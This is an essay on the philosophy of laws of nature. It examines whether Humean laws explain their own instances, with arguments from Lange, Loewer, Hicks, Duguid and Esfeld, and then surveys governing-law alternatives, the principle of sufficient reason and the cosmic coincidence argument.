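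Fred Dretske's older complaint was that explaining an instance by a generalisation is no better than deriving *Q* from "*P* and *Q*". Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, opposes Humeanism but thinks that this complaint begs the question. A Humean law is a regularity that also belongs to the best system, and perhaps its membership enables it to explain things that "All the apples in the basket are red" cannot. The circularity argument is harder to answer because it starts from the premise that laws explain, so Humeans have to show how laws could do so if their own instances make them laws.

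The same reasoning has other odd results besides self-explanation. Miller (2014) points out in *Humean scientific explanation* that it implies that a flame that burned yellow in a salt mine five hundred years ago helps to explain why sodium burns yellow in a laboratory today. It also implies that an electron that curves a century from now helps to explain why another has just curved.

### Loewer's two kinds of explanation

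Loewer replied in 2012 that "explain" means different things in steps 2 and 3. The electron's curving explains the law *metaphysically*, since it is part of what the law consists in. The law explains the curving *scientifically*, by showing why it happened given earlier conditions, such as the electron's speed when it entered the field. Loewer thinks the explanations seem circular only if we confuse these two senses.

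Duguid illustrates the difference with the Scottish physician John Arbuthnot's discovery that more boys than girls were born in London in each of 82 successive years. If each year had been like a coin toss, the odds against this would have been about 5 × 10²⁴ to one. A metaphysical explanation would list the state of every particle over those years and work out which arrangements amounted to the birth of a boy or a girl. We would then know what the regularity consisted in, but it would still look like a coincidence. The same list would account equally well for the Great Fire of London and for anything that happened in other galaxies.

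The biologist Ronald Fisher offered a scientific explanation of why more boys than girls are born. Boys are more likely than girls to die before puberty, and natural selection favours having more children of whichever sex would otherwise be scarcer among adults. We should therefore expect more boys than girls at birth in large populations generally.

The two explanations are different, but this does not show that they cannot be combined. Bhogal's warm room example already involved such a combination, and Lange argued in 2013 that there is a general rule for making them.

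### Lange's principle

Philosophers say that D grounds E when E consists in D or holds in virtue of D. Under Lange's rule, if D grounds E and E scientifically explains F, then D scientifically explains F. The rule also applies to partial grounds and partial explanations.

A balloon, for example, expands because the pressure inside it is greater than the pressure outside. The pressure inside consists in the forces with which gas molecules strike the rubber. The rule therefore implies that these forces help to explain why the balloon expands, and they clearly do. The thought behind the rule is that if E is nothing more than D, then D must explain whatever E explains.

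Philosophers often reason the same way about chance. A coin's chance of landing heads helps to explain why about half of a long series of tosses come up heads. If the chance were just the proportion of heads in that series, the proportion would have to explain itself, so they conclude that the chance must be something else.

When we apply the principle to the electron, the explanation becomes circular again. The curving helps to ground the Lorentz force law, and the law helps to explain the curving scientifically, so the curving helps to explain itself scientifically. Loewer's distinction may be sound, but it no longer lets the Humean avoid the circularity. A Humean who rejects the principle has to explain why it works so well for the balloon.

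### Lions and water droplets

Hicks and van Elswyk offered a counterexample to Lange's principle in 2015. In it, a lion keeps prey out of a region. The lion's position consists partly in the position of one electron in its body, so by Lange's principle the electron's position helps to explain why there is so little prey. But if the electron had been somewhere else, the lion would still have been there and prey would still have been scarce.

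Miller gives a similar example. The temperature of the air in a room helps to explain how fast a droplet of condensation slides down a glass. That temperature depends on the energies of all the air molecules, yet the energy of any one of them seems irrelevant to the droplet. The air could have had the same temperature if that molecule had moved more slowly, and the molecule could have had the same energy in warmer or colder air. Miller thinks laws are similar. The Lorentz force law could have held in a universe without our electron, and the electron's path is compatible with many other laws. The curving of that path might therefore help to ground the law without explaining what the law explains.

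Miller admits that the two cases differ in an important way. The molecule could have kept its energy while the droplet moved at another speed, but the electron could not have kept its path while taking another. Miller answers that an explanation by a law treats the electron as just one more charged particle in a field, so the particulars of this one are irrelevant. That fairly describes what physicists leave out when they explain the curve, but Lange can reply that the law they cite still consists partly of the curve.

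In 2018, Lange gave a better answer to the lion example. Many explanations contain an unspoken "rather than", and two of them can be chained together only if the contrast the first explains is the one the second relies on. *Breaking the explanatory circle* (Hicks 2020) gives the example of someone who is tipsy because he drank a Pabst, and drank a Pabst because he prefers it to Heineken. His preference does not explain why he is tipsy, since a Heineken would have had the same effect. It explains why he drank a Pabst rather than a Heineken, but he is tipsy because he drank a Pabst rather than nothing.

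In the lion's case, the contrasts do not match. The presence of the one electron explains why the region contains this exact lion rather than the same lion minus an electron, but prey is scarce because there is a lion rather than no lion. With our electron and the Lorentz force law, the contrasts do seem to match. If the electron had flown straight on and everything else had stayed the same, the regularity would have been false and there would have been no such law. And the electron curved rather than flying straight on because there is such a law rather than none.

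Counterexamples to Lange's principle could not help Humeans much. Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski point out that the principle does not have to hold everywhere. If it holds for even some laws and their instances, Humean explanations by those laws are circular.

Miller also considers whether Humeans could accept that some facts help to explain themselves. Imagine a universe of thirteen particles, each either blue or green. The universe is in a certain state when exactly seven particles are blue, including at least one of two particles called *a* and *b*. Being in this state seems to help explain why *a* is blue, although *a*'s being blue is part of what the state consists of. If all the permitted arrangements are equally likely, *a* is blue in 924 out of 1,386 of them, or two-thirds. The state is therefore a reason to expect *a* to be blue, but it may explain this no better than a falling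 barometer explains a storm, so the example gives little reason to accept self-explanation.

### The regularity and the fact that it is a law

The philosopher Dan Marshall rejects step 2, the premise that instances explain the regularity. As Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski describe his view, he distinguishes the regularity that charged particles curve in magnetic fields from the fact that this regularity is a law. The regularity explains why our electron curved. The electron's curving helps explain only why the regularity is a law, because it is part of the reason the regularity belongs to the best system. The explanation of the curving is not circular, since it uses the regularity but not the fact that the regularity is a law.

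To say this, Marshall has to deny that the regularity holds because of its instances. Such a denial is hard to believe for most general truths. If every apple in a bowl is red, this is surely because this apple is red, and that one, and so on. Stefan Roski, whom Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski cite, doubts that one can treat laws differently. He argues that any reason to think the instances make the regularity a *law* is equally a reason to think they make it true. Marshall's view is also close to Kovacs's, and Esfeld would have the same trouble with it, since he derives charge from the motion.

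Miller describes two other ways to reject step 2. A Humean could refuse to talk about grounding and say only that the laws could not have been different unless something in the mosaic had been different too. This avoids the argument, but it gives up the idea that events are more basic than laws, which Esfeld expresses by saying that the motion "fixes" the laws. Or a Humean could reverse the usual order, so that facts about the whole universe ground facts about its parts. The electron would then curve partly in virtue of how the whole universe is, and its curving would not ground the law. Esfeld might accept this more readily than most Humeans would, because his particles already get their identity from their distances from everything else. But reversing the order means denying that a long conjunction is true because each of its parts is true.

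Lange thinks the circle remains even if we accept Marshall's distinction. An accidental regularity could not explain why the electron curved, so this regularity must be able to explain it because it is a law. The electron's curving helps to make the regularity a law. The curving therefore helps to explain why the law can explain the curving, which Lange considers just as bad as self-explanation. He compares this to a defence of induction by the philosopher Max Black. Black argued that inferring the future from the past has usually worked, so it will probably work next time. His conclusion is not among his premises, but we can reach it from them only by trusting induction.

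### Laws as rules of inference

Hicks rejects step 3 and denies that laws explain events. A beer is bitter because the brewer put in a lot of hops. The generalisation that heavily hopped beers are bitter explains why the hops explain the bitterness. Hicks points out that laws are not events, that they do not cause anything, and that nobody can add or remove a law the way a brewer can add or remove hops. Because laws and events are so different, it would be strange for them to play the same part in an explanation. On this view, a law is more like a rule of inference than a premise. The electron curved because it entered the field with a certain charge and speed, and the Lorentz force law explains why these facts explain the curve.

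Hempel and Oppenheim's model would need only a small change, since an explanation would still have to use a law. Duguid nevertheless considers it a serious drawback to deny that laws explain events, because scientists constantly cite laws to explain events and Humeans pride themselves on respecting science. Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski object that the laws in a best system are true statements, whereas rules of inference are neither true nor false. This objection seems less serious, because if it is true that all heavily hopped beers are bitter, we can use that truth to justify inferring that a particular heavily hopped beer is bitter.

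Lange's principle that a fact cannot explain why something else explains it would still rule out this view, so Hicks turns to the contrasts. The law explains why entering the field explains the electron's curve rather than merely coming before it. The electron curves in both cases, so we need to know why the regularity is a law rather than an accident. Whether the electron curved or flew straight on has no bearing on this, because if it had flown straight on, the regularity would have been false rather than accidental.

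Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski try to re-establish the circularity with a different contrast. They argue that, for a Humean, the electron's curving, rather than some fact outside the mosaic, helps make the regularity a law rather than an accident. But a contrast has to show how things could have turned out otherwise, and it is hard to see how a fact outside the mosaic would have made the regularity accidental. Hicks seems to have the stronger argument here.

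This helps a Humean like Lewis, who counts charge among the basic properties of things, but not Esfeld. Hicks can leave the law out of the explanation because the electron's charge and the magnetic field explain the curve without it. On Esfeld's view, a particle has its charge because of how it and everything else move, and this curve is part of that motion. The curve therefore helps to ground the charge that helps to explain it, so the explanation is circular even without the law.

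The contrasts match in this case too. A charged particle might respond to a field only once in its history. It then counts as charged rather than neutral because it curved rather than flying straight, and it curved rather than flying straight because it is charged rather than neutral. Esfeld could try to explain the curve by the earlier distances between particles instead, but those distances do not determine what happens next without masses and charges. A Super-Humean therefore has to reject step 4 by denying that the two explanations can be chained together.

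### Lange's argument of 2023

Humeans who reject step 4 say that metaphysical and scientific explanations are too different to combine. Lange's latest argument is an attempt to get round this by using only metaphysical explanations. In terms of the electron, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The electron's curving helps to ground the fact that the regularity is a law rather than an accident.
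2. The fact that it is a law rather than an accident helps to ground its power to explain the curving.
3. Therefore, the electron's curving helps to ground the law's power to explain that same curving.

Nearly all philosophers who write about grounding accept that it passes along a chain in this way. The middle contrast, between a law and an accident, is also the same in both premises. Lange defends the first premise by pointing out that each further charged particle that curves gives the regularity more to cover, so the regularity adds more to the informativeness of the best system and there is a stronger case for including it.

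One weak point in Lange's argument is how much a single electron can contribute. He concedes that the regularity might well have been a law without this case, but says that the case still helps, as one could say of a single vote for a candidate who wins by a million. However, this fits badly with his answer to the lion, which relied on the lion still being there without the electron. If making no difference disqualifies the electron in the lion example, it should disqualify this one too. Humeans would be unwise to rely on this objection alone, because all the instances together do make a difference. If charged particles had hardly ever crossed magnetic fields, the regularity might not have been worth including in the best system.

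Lange expects Humeans to accept the conclusion but deny that it is a problem. The circle looks vicious if the electron's curving depends on the law, as it would if laws governed events. Humeans deny that it depends on the law. The law explains the curve by unifying it with other curves, and it can do this even if that curve helped to make it a law.

Lange answers that this saves Humean explanation by making it so thin that it hardly counts as explanation. He thinks that explaining something means finding what is responsible for it. The great unifications in physics brought many things under a few laws, but they also found what was responsible for those things. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, traced Boyle's law to the motion of molecules. He admits that there is no conclusive argument against Humeanism here.

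### Placing an event in a pattern

Duguid had already accepted a thinner kind of explanation. On this view, if I say my pen fell because of gravity, I am pointing out that massive objects generally move towards one another and that my pen is another case of this. I have not identified anything that acts on the pen. In the same way, the Lorentz force law places our electron in the same pattern as the electrons that drew the picture in old television sets and the particles that spiral towards the poles and light up the aurora.

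Explanations of this kind do not support step 4. The law is a pattern that the electron fits into. The mosaic that grounds the law is the whole history of the universe, which is far too varied to be such a pattern. The list of particles behind the London births had the same defect, since it contained the regularity without making it visible. Duguid's reply resembles Bhogal's appeal to unification, but Humeans who prefer other accounts of explanation, including Hempel's, can also use it.

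Duguid can also explain why the balloon is different. Physicists have shown how to derive the laws of gases from the laws that govern molecules, so the balloon's expansion fits a pattern at both levels. Such a derivation takes a lot of scientific work, and nobody can assume one exists just because one thing consists in another. As Esfeld and Deckert concede about salt, a description of distances alone would leave out the important patterns.

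Duguid gives everyday examples to show that this kind of explanation is familiar. The All Blacks, New Zealand's rugby team, performed a haka before their last match because they always perform one. A student sits at the back of the lecture theatre because all the cool kids sit there. Lange replies that an explanation like the one about the student only hints at the real one, which is perhaps that the student wants to look cool or has the same reason for sitting there as everyone else.

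Lange is right about these examples. We accept such answers because we assume that something produces the pattern, such as a tradition or a wish, and a Humean says that nothing does so at the most basic level of physics. Examples from physics support Duguid better. Someone who learns that the television and the aurora obey the same law understands both better, although neither affects the other. Anyone who insists that this isn't explanation, because nothing has turned out to be responsible for both, comes close to assuming that Humeanism is false.

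Dorst gives another reason for rejecting step 4. Science and metaphysics seek explanations for different purposes. Scientists ultimately value explanations because theories that explain well also predict well. Kepler's laws cover planets and Galileo's law covers falling bodies, but it is unclear how to apply either to a meteor that falls from space to the ground. Newton's theory covers the whole journey. Metaphysicians are not trying to predict anything, so we have no reason to expect whatever grounds a scientific explanation to be a scientific explanation itself. In the balloon example, Dorst suggests that the step from molecules to pressure is already a scientific explanation, because physicists discovered it in their work.

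This also lets Dorst explain what is wrong with self-explanation. If "It curved because it curved" were acceptable, we could explain every fact in the same way and would never learn what to expect next. We can use the Lorentz force law to predict what the next electron will do, even if the electron that curved helped to make it a law. But Dorst also says that a scientific theory is true because it does best by these predictive standards. Esfeld could perhaps accept that about laws and charges, but as a scientific realist he could not accept it about the particles, whose existence and motion are not supposed to depend on what is useful to anyone.

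### Why charged particles curve at all

If Lange is right, Humean laws cannot explain even a single electron's path, and Esfeld loses the ordinary explanations that he says a Super-Humean can keep. Esfeld keeps those explanations if Duguid is right that patterns can explain events, but only in the sense that citing a law shows where an event fits in a pattern. A Super-Humean cannot expect a stronger kind of explanation, because the replies that preserve more of our ordinary idea of explanation, such as Hicks's, treat charge as something more than a summary of motion.

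Neither result would explain the pattern itself. Duguid says explicitly that "nothing is responsible for the mosaic being a certain way". Like Bhogal, Miller notes that the widest patterns have no larger pattern to fit into, and suggests that Humeans may see this as a strength of their view.

If laws are rules of inference, some regularities follow from them without any premises. For example, if the Lorentz force law were fundamental (physicists in fact derive it from quantum electrodynamics), it would follow from the rules alone that charged particles curve in magnetic fields. Hicks calls such a regularity "null explained", meaning that it has an explanation in which nothing does the explaining, and leans towards counting this as real explanation. An accident, such as the absence of mile-wide gold spheres, does not follow from the rules alone.

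This is a useful way to distinguish a basic law from an accident. But the rule that lets us derive the regularity is the regularity itself. Someone who wanted to know why charged particles curve rather than fly straight would learn only that their curving is a basic law. Believers in governing laws think the question deserves a better answer.

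## Whether anything behind the regularities would explain them

A better answer would have to cite something other than the motion, such as a property that makes particles attract one another or a law that governs them. Esfeld thinks nothing of this kind could help, and his main argument comes from a joke by Molière.

### The power to put people to sleep

In *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical student why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue, a power to cause sleep, and they congratulate him. The answer is useless because a dormitive virtue is just whatever it is about opium that puts people to sleep.

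Esfeld argues that mass does not explain why bodies attract one another, because physicists define gravitational mass by its role in making them do so. We learn nothing if we are told that bodies attract one another because they have a property whose function is to make them attract one another. He applies the same argument to everything else he leaves out of his ontology, even absolute space, whose geometry physicists define so as to allow for the distances it would have to explain.

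The argument assumes that something we define by an effect cannot explain that effect. As a general claim, this is false. In 1846 Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted course. He identified the planet by its effect on Uranus, and it did explain that effect. Astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. Opium's effect also has a good explanation, although the student's was bad. Chemists isolated morphine from opium early in the nineteenth century, and in the 1970s pharmacologists found the receptors in the brain to which morphine binds.

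Esfeld can reply that Neptune has a size and an orbit apart from its effect on Uranus, and that morphine has a chemical structure apart from its effect on patients. Mass has no such further features. All that physicists know about it is how it affects motion.

### What mass does besides attract

But mass affects motion in more than one way. Mach's definition lets us compare the masses of two carts by making them collide on a smooth track. Gravity plays no part in this measurement, yet if one cart has three times the mass of the other, the earth also pulls on it three times as hard. So if we define mass by collisions, the statement that a cart weighs more because it has more mass is not empty. The two measures agree very closely. In 2022 the team running MICROSCOPE, a French satellite experiment, reported that titanium and platinum fall at the same rate to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

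A doctor might find that the batches of opium that make patients sleep longest also relieve pain best. A single active ingredient would explain the match, even if the doctor knew nothing about it except its two effects. In the same way, a single property could explain why bodies that are hard to accelerate are also strongly attracted.

For Esfeld, the match is one more regularity, in which the same number summarises how bodies collide and how they attract. Anyone who thinks that one property underlies both still has to explain why it has both effects. Writing both into the definition explains no more than Molière's student would by saying that opium has the virtue of causing sleep and relieving pain. The chemistry of morphine does explain why opium has those effects. Physicists also explained the match in mass, through general relativity rather than by looking for an underlying property.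 In that theory, the straightest path through spacetime is the same for titanium and platinum, so there is no separate gravitational pull to match the body's resistance to acceleration. Esfeld can count this as a wider pattern.

The opium argument therefore proves less than Esfeld wants it to. A property like mass can explain one kind of behaviour if we identify it by another kind. But if we define it by everything it does, we cannot cite it to explain why anything behaves in all those ways.

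### Does it help if bodies have to attract?

Many philosophers would say that Esfeld has left out necessity, which is the main point. If mass attracts by its nature, then massive bodies must attract one another. Esfeld agrees that the pattern would then be necessary, but he denies that "merely shifting the status of something from contingent to necessary" explains it any better.

Necessity sometimes seems to explain an outcome that is actually explained by arithmetic. In an example of Lange's, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She was bound to fail, because 23 is not divisible by 3. If someone told her only that her failure was necessary, she would know not to try again, but she wouldn't know why she had failed.

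Suppose that mass by its nature attracts with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A property whose force weakened with the cube of the distance would then be a different property, which we can call schmass. Mass would necessarily obey the inverse-square law, but only because nothing that broke the law would count as mass. The fact that particles have mass and not schmass would be just as contingent as the original pattern, and no better explained.

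Necessity does more to explain why there are stable patterns at all. If a stone's mass makes it fall today, the same mass will make it fall tomorrow, so we do not have to accept each fall as a separate fact. This is a gain as long as the stone keeps its mass, but Hildebrand, in *Non-Humean theories of natural necessity*, mentions a worry that believers in dispositions cannot easily explain why objects keep their dispositions.

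Esfeld thinks the necessity also creates new problems. If absolute space exists, moving the whole universe three metres to the left would make a real difference that nobody could detect. And if mass is a property that a particle has by itself, someone has to explain how it affects other particles millions of kilometres away.

### Relations between universals

Fred Dretske, Michael Tooley and David Armstrong proposed, in separate works between 1977 and 1983, that laws are relations between universals. A universal is something that many things can share, as two electrons share the universal of having a certain mass. Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, illustrate the proposal with *F* = *ma*. On this view, the world contains particles and also a universal for each mass, force and acceleration. A relation called necessitation connects having mass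 *m* and being under force *F* with having acceleration *F*/*m*, so any particle with that mass under that force must accelerate at that rate.

It is unclear why a relation between universals should affect particles. Lewis complained that calling the relation "necessitation" does not enable it to necessitate anything. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer replies that anyone who introduces something basic may stipulate what it does. We can therefore define the relation as one that makes every *F* a *G* whenever it connects *F* with *G*. This answers Lewis but leaves the theory open to Esfeld's objection, because the definition now mentions the regularity that the relation should explain.

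One clear advantage of the theory is that it offers an answer to why there are regularities at all. Hildebrand, who notes that this is controversial, points out that regularities seem to result whichever universals the relation connects. Because the relation connects kinds of thing, it cannot make one electron curve to the left while an exact duplicate in the same circumstances curves to the right. But the theory doesn't explain why we have these regularities rather than others. Armstrong held that the relation could have connected other universals, and nothing in the theory explains why it connects mass, force and acceleration as it does.

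### Powers in the particles

Alexander Bird locates the necessity in the properties of particles, writing that laws "spring from within the properties themselves". Negative charge, for example, is by its nature a disposition to attract positive charge, so no law has to impose this behaviour from outside. Chen and Goldstein discuss a version by Heather Demarest, in which the first arrangement of particles, together with their dispositions, produces all the later motion. Her laws are the best summary of every history that such dispositions could produce, whereas Lewis's summarise only the actual one.

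The opium argument applies to this account better than to any other, because a dormitive virtue is a disposition. Bird can explain why charged particles obey the laws of charge, since a property that worked differently would not be charge. But as with mass and schmass, this does not explain why there are particles with charge.

Some laws are also hard to explain by the dispositions of individual particles. The total energy of an isolated system stays constant, but no single particle seems to have a disposition to keep it constant. Hildebrand lists conservation laws among those that critics think dispositions cannot account for. Chen and Goldstein say they do not fully understand what it means to call properties "active".

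### Laws that produce the future

Tim Maudlin treats laws and the direction of time as basic and does not analyse them in terms of anything else. On his view, the laws act on the state of the universe at one time to produce its later states, so everything that happens comes ultimately from the initial state. This gives explanation a direction, which Esfeld's laws do not. For example, the flagpole and the sunlight produce the shadow, and not the reverse.

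On Maudlin's view, laws produce later states of the universe from earlier ones, so he has to exclude many laws. In empty space, Einstein's equation amounts to ten equations. Six describe how the geometry of space changes over time. The other four restrict what it can be like at a single moment, so they don't produce later states. Chen and Goldstein quote the philosopher Craig Callender, who finds it unacceptable to deny without good reason that those four are laws. In relativity, there is also no fact about which distant events happen at the same time, so there is no single "state of the universe" for the laws to act on.

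Maudlin believes that the past, present and future are equally real, which makes it puzzling how laws could produce events. If tomorrow's fall exists in the same sense as today's, it is hard to say what a law does to bring it about.

### Laws that constrain the whole of history

Chen and Goldstein keep basic laws but drop the idea that laws produce later states from earlier ones, so their laws only constrain what happens. *F* = *ma*, for example, rules out every history in which some particle's acceleration differs from the force on it divided by its mass. Such a law does not need to mention time, so Gauss's law, which relates electric charges to the field around them, can constrain the world just as well as a law of motion. Emily Adlam independently proposed a similar account in *Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021) and suggested that Humeans may struggle with laws about what is possible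 or impossible.

To show how a constraint can explain, Chen and Goldstein imagine a flat world whose matter forms the Mandelbrot set, a shape with an endlessly intricate edge. Each point of the plane corresponds to a number *c*. Whether there is matter at a point depends on what happens when you start with 0, square it and add *c*, then keep doing the same to each result. For *c* = −1 the results alternate between 0 and −1 forever, so there is matter at that point. For *c* = 1 they go 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and keep growing without limit, so that point is empty. Anyone living in this world would be amazed to find that such a short rule yields the whole shape.

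A Humean can say almost all of this too, since the rule would be an excellent summary and deriving the shape from it would unify a huge number of facts. Chen and Goldstein add that the rule is a basic fact and that the matter has to conform to it. Without simplicity, this addition seems to explain little. Suppose the basic law of some world were a complete list of where all the matter is. No law could constrain a world more tightly, but if we asked why there was matter at a certain point, we could only answer that the point was on the list.

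Chen and Goldstein accept that constraints do not always explain by themselves, and that a satisfying explanation also needs a simple law. But they treat simplicity as a guide to finding the laws, not as part of what makes something a law, so nothing in their account rules out the list. Hildebrand first raised a similar objection to basic laws in *Can Primitive Laws Explain?*. If a basic law can have any content, explaining why we have laws that lead to regularities is no easier than explaining why there are regularities.

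It is also unclear what it means for a law to constrain what happens. One suggestion is that the law makes an "either–or" statement true, where the alternatives are all the histories the law permits. But an "either–or" statement is true because one of its alternatives is true, and here that alternative is the actual history. Coates (2025), in *The Grounding Conception of Governance*, doubts that such a fact could limit what happens if what happens makes it true. He adds that philosophers have only begun to develop this kind of account.

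### Emery on laws and their instances

If laws govern events, we should be able to say how the two are related. Emery (2019) argues in *Laws and their instances* that laws ground their instances. In *The Governing Conception of Laws*, Emery argues from scientific practice that laws must govern, and distinguishes explanations that only help us understand something from those that identify the reason why it happened. The clearest examples of the second kind cite a cause or a ground. Laws do not seem to cause anything, so grounding is the natural alternative for anyone who thinks a law is a reason why things happen.

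In one of Emery's instances of *F* = *ma*, somebody applies a force of one newton to a rock, and the rock then travels at one metre per second. If the law grounds this sequence, Humeans face a circularity problem, because on their view the sequence also helps to ground the law. Loewer's distinction between metaphysical and scientific explanation would no longer help, since both explanations would be metaphysical.

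Coates objects that the law could have held even if nobody had pushed the rock. Most philosophers think that a full ground guarantees what it grounds, and *F* = *ma* does not guarantee that this push and this motion occur. Emery takes the connection between laws and their instances as a reason to give up that requirement. Coates replies that we should still expect a deterministic law to guarantee its own instances.

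If the law and the push instead ground the motion together, the motion is less fundamental than the push, since philosophers usually take a ground to be more fundamental than what it grounds. The world would then become less fundamental with each new event. Hicks makes a related objection that if the hops cause the beer's bitterness and a law grounds it, an explanation that seemed to be of one kind is a mixture of two.

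Coates objects to grounding as an account of governing, which leaves open that laws govern in some other way. But the objections weaken Emery's case against Humeans, because it relies on grounding. Even if Emery is right and a law explains the rock's motion, one can still ask why that law exists.

### Foster's lawgiver

In *The Divine Lawmaker* (2004), the British philosopher John Foster argues that laws, as forms of natural necessity, explain why nature has behaved regularly so far. He thinks it incredible that gravity should have been so consistent by chance. But this necessity is hard to understand. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Foster argues that it cannot be logical necessity, because we can conceive of a world with the same things in it and different laws. It is odd to call laws necessary if they could have been different. Foster rejects several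 attempts to explain this and concludes that governing laws make sense only as regularities that God imposes on nature.

In *The Divine Lawmaker*, another review of the book, Oppy stresses that Foster's God imposes regularities *as* regularities. Stones all fall alike because God decides that they should, rather than deciding separately that each stone should fall.

Hildebrand compares explanations of this type to a story about poker. The dealer immediately deals himself a royal flush, and somebody suggests that a demon arranged the cards because she wanted you to lose. Such a demon would make you lose, but her wanting that is at least as puzzling as the royal flush. Hildebrand concludes that an explanation of regularities must not leave us with a question as hard as the one we started with. We may have no better idea why God would want regularities than why there are any.

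That standard seems too strict. Newton explained the tides by gravity, even though his explanation raised the question of how gravity could act across empty space, which was at least as hard. The demon is a bad explanation mainly because nothing else supports her existence and she accounts for only one hand of cards. A believer can say more about God than the story says about the demon. Perhaps God wanted creatures who could make plans, and nobody can plan in a world without regularities. A relation between universals cannot have a reason of this kind. But the reason does not explain why there are these regularities rather than others, because people could plan equally well if gravity were very slightly stronger.

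### Everyone has to stop somewhere

Each of these accounts raises a further question. We can ask why particles have charge, why necessitation connects the universals it does, why there are these basic laws, or why God exists. Humeans sometimes conclude that they are no worse off than their opponents, because explanations, like derivations, presumably have to end somewhere, and their opponents have only put off the end by one step.

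*From Humean Laws to a Neo-Kantian Spacetime* (2023) makes a similar point about views, like Humeanism, on which motion is prior to laws. A defender of such a view can explain some motion by more fundamental motion, but the more fundamental motion then has no explanation.

The regress argument shows at most that explanation stops somewhere, and it could be used to defend any stopping point equally well. In 1800, a chemist could have used it to defend stopping at the fact that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight. Within a few years, Dalton explained those proportions by atoms. To show that we should stop at regularities, a Humean has to add that the next step would explain nothing, and Esfeld needs the opium argument for that. If the opium argument works, he does not need the regress argument.

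The stopping places also differ in how much they leave unexplained. If a law governs a world of Newtonian particles, we have to accept only the law and the state of the particles at one moment, and the rest of history happens because of these. In a Humean world, no part of the motion happens because of any other part or because of the law, so we have to accept all of it. A Humean can *derive* the later motion from the same premises, but the Humean view still has more facts that nothing else makes true. Someone who thinks a good theory should have few such facts therefore has a reason to go one step further than Esfeld, provided that a law can make things happen at all.

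Not everyone accepts that regularities need explaining. Armstrong said of the idea that they do not, "If you believe that, I say, you can believe anything." This expresses a common reaction but is hardly an argument. He would have one if every fact had to have an explanation. *Do laws explain regularities?*, a 2016 blog post, asks why Humeans should accept that laws explain regularities, and its author cannot recall seeing a credible argument for it.

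### The principle of sufficient reason

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted the principle of sufficient reason, according to which every fact has a reason why it is so and not otherwise. If the principle is true, something explains the regularities in nature, and Humeans are wrong to say that nothing does. Esfeld's claim could still be true, because it is only about science.

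In 1983, the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued against a strong form of the principle, on which every truth has a reason that guarantees it. Call a truth contingent if it could have been false. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let *P* be the statement that joins all contingent truths together with "and". *P* could have been false, so it is contingent too.
2. By the principle, some truth *R* is a sufficient reason for *P*, so *R* guarantees *P*.
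3. *R* cannot be necessary, because whatever a necessary truth guarantees is also necessary, and *P* is not.
4. *R* cannot be contingent either, because it would then be part of *P*. A reason for the whole of *P* would have to be a reason for *R*, and no contingent truth is a sufficient reason for itself.
5. Therefore, if there are any contingent truths, the principle is false.

Suppose the only two contingent truths are that bodies attract one another and that God wanted them to. God's wish explains the attraction, but we also need a reason for the wish. If God's nature guaranteed the wish, and God could not have had a different nature, then bodies had to attract one another. If nothing guaranteed the wish, it has no sufficient reason.

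To keep the strong principle, we would have to say that every truth is necessary, so that nobody could have dropped the stone a second later than they did. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza accepted something like this, but most people would rather accept that at least one contingent truth has no sufficient reason. That truth could be a regularity, as Esfeld thinks, but for all the argument shows, it could equally be a law or a choice that God made.

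The philosopher Alexander Pruss defends a weaker principle by denying that an explanation has to guarantee what it explains. Smoking can explain why a heavy smoker got lung cancer, even though most heavy smokers never get it. God's reasons might likewise explain why he created an orderly world without forcing him to create it. Every truth could then have an explanation while many truths remained contingent.

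This seems right about explanation, but it helps Esfeld's opponents less than they might hope. The woman's smoking explains why she got cancer, but not why she got it when her brother, who smoked just as much, did not. Esfeld's question often has this form, since we want to know why particles attract one another rather than repel one another. A principle weak enough to survive van Inwagen's argument may not guarantee that such a question has an answer.

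Another reply goes back to Hume, who thought that once we have explained each member of a collection, it is unreasonable to ask for an explanation of the whole. Suppose that every regularity follows from a wider one and the series never ends, which Hempel's view of science at least allows. Each regularity would then have an explanation. Van Inwagen's argument works only if we would still need a reason for all of them together, and if Hume is right, we would not. Esfeld would then be wrong that scientific understanding comes to an end, even if the world contained only particles and their motions.

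## Whether unexplained regularity would be a coincidence

Someone who thinks many facts have no explanation might still expect the regularities in nature to have one. If a leaf lands on a particular flagstone, there may be no interesting reason it landed there and not on the next one. But if every leaf in the garden landed on the same flagstone, we would look for a reason, because without one the pattern would be an enormous coincidence. Many critics of Humeanism think the regularity of the whole world would be a coincidence of this kind if nothing explained it.

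John Foster discusses gravity in *Induction, explanation, and natural necessity* (1982). Bodies could have moved in infinitely many ways that did not fit the law of gravitation, and people would have had countless occasions to notice. If their motion has fit the law merely by accident, Foster argues, the coincidence is "so astonishing as to make the accident-hypothesis quite literally incredible".

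Filomeno, in *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?* (2021), develops a comparison by the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the pixels on a screen light up at random, the noise might very rarely resemble a frame from a film. In this comparison, if Humeans are right, the world is like a screen on which the noise happens to show the whole of *A Clockwork Orange*. Beebee, in *Does Anything Hold the Universe Together?* (2006), quotes Strawson's claim that such views make the world's regularity "a complete and continuous fluke".

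A connection between one event and the next would not be enough to remove the coincidence. Beebee cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who distinguishes such a connection from a "straitjacket" on the whole course of events. Even if flicking a switch today really does make the light come on, that does not guarantee that flicking it tomorrow will do the same. Explaining the order in nature would therefore require a straitjacket.

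### Counting the orderly histories

Filomeno turns these comparisons into an argument:

1. Laws only summarise what happens, as Humeans say.
2. The actual history of the world is highly regular.
3. Irregular histories vastly outnumber highly regular ones.
4. If we have no evidence that favours any of several possibilities, we should give them all the same probability. (This is the principle of indifference.)
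5. If Humeans are right, we have no reason to think any history more likely than any other.
6. Therefore, we should give every history the same probability.
7. Therefore, a highly regular history is overwhelmingly unlikely.
8. Overwhelmingly unlikely events demand an explanation.
9. Therefore, the regularity of the actual history demands an explanation, which Humeans do not provide.

Believers in governing laws can reject premise 5, because they think that laws make some histories more likely than others.

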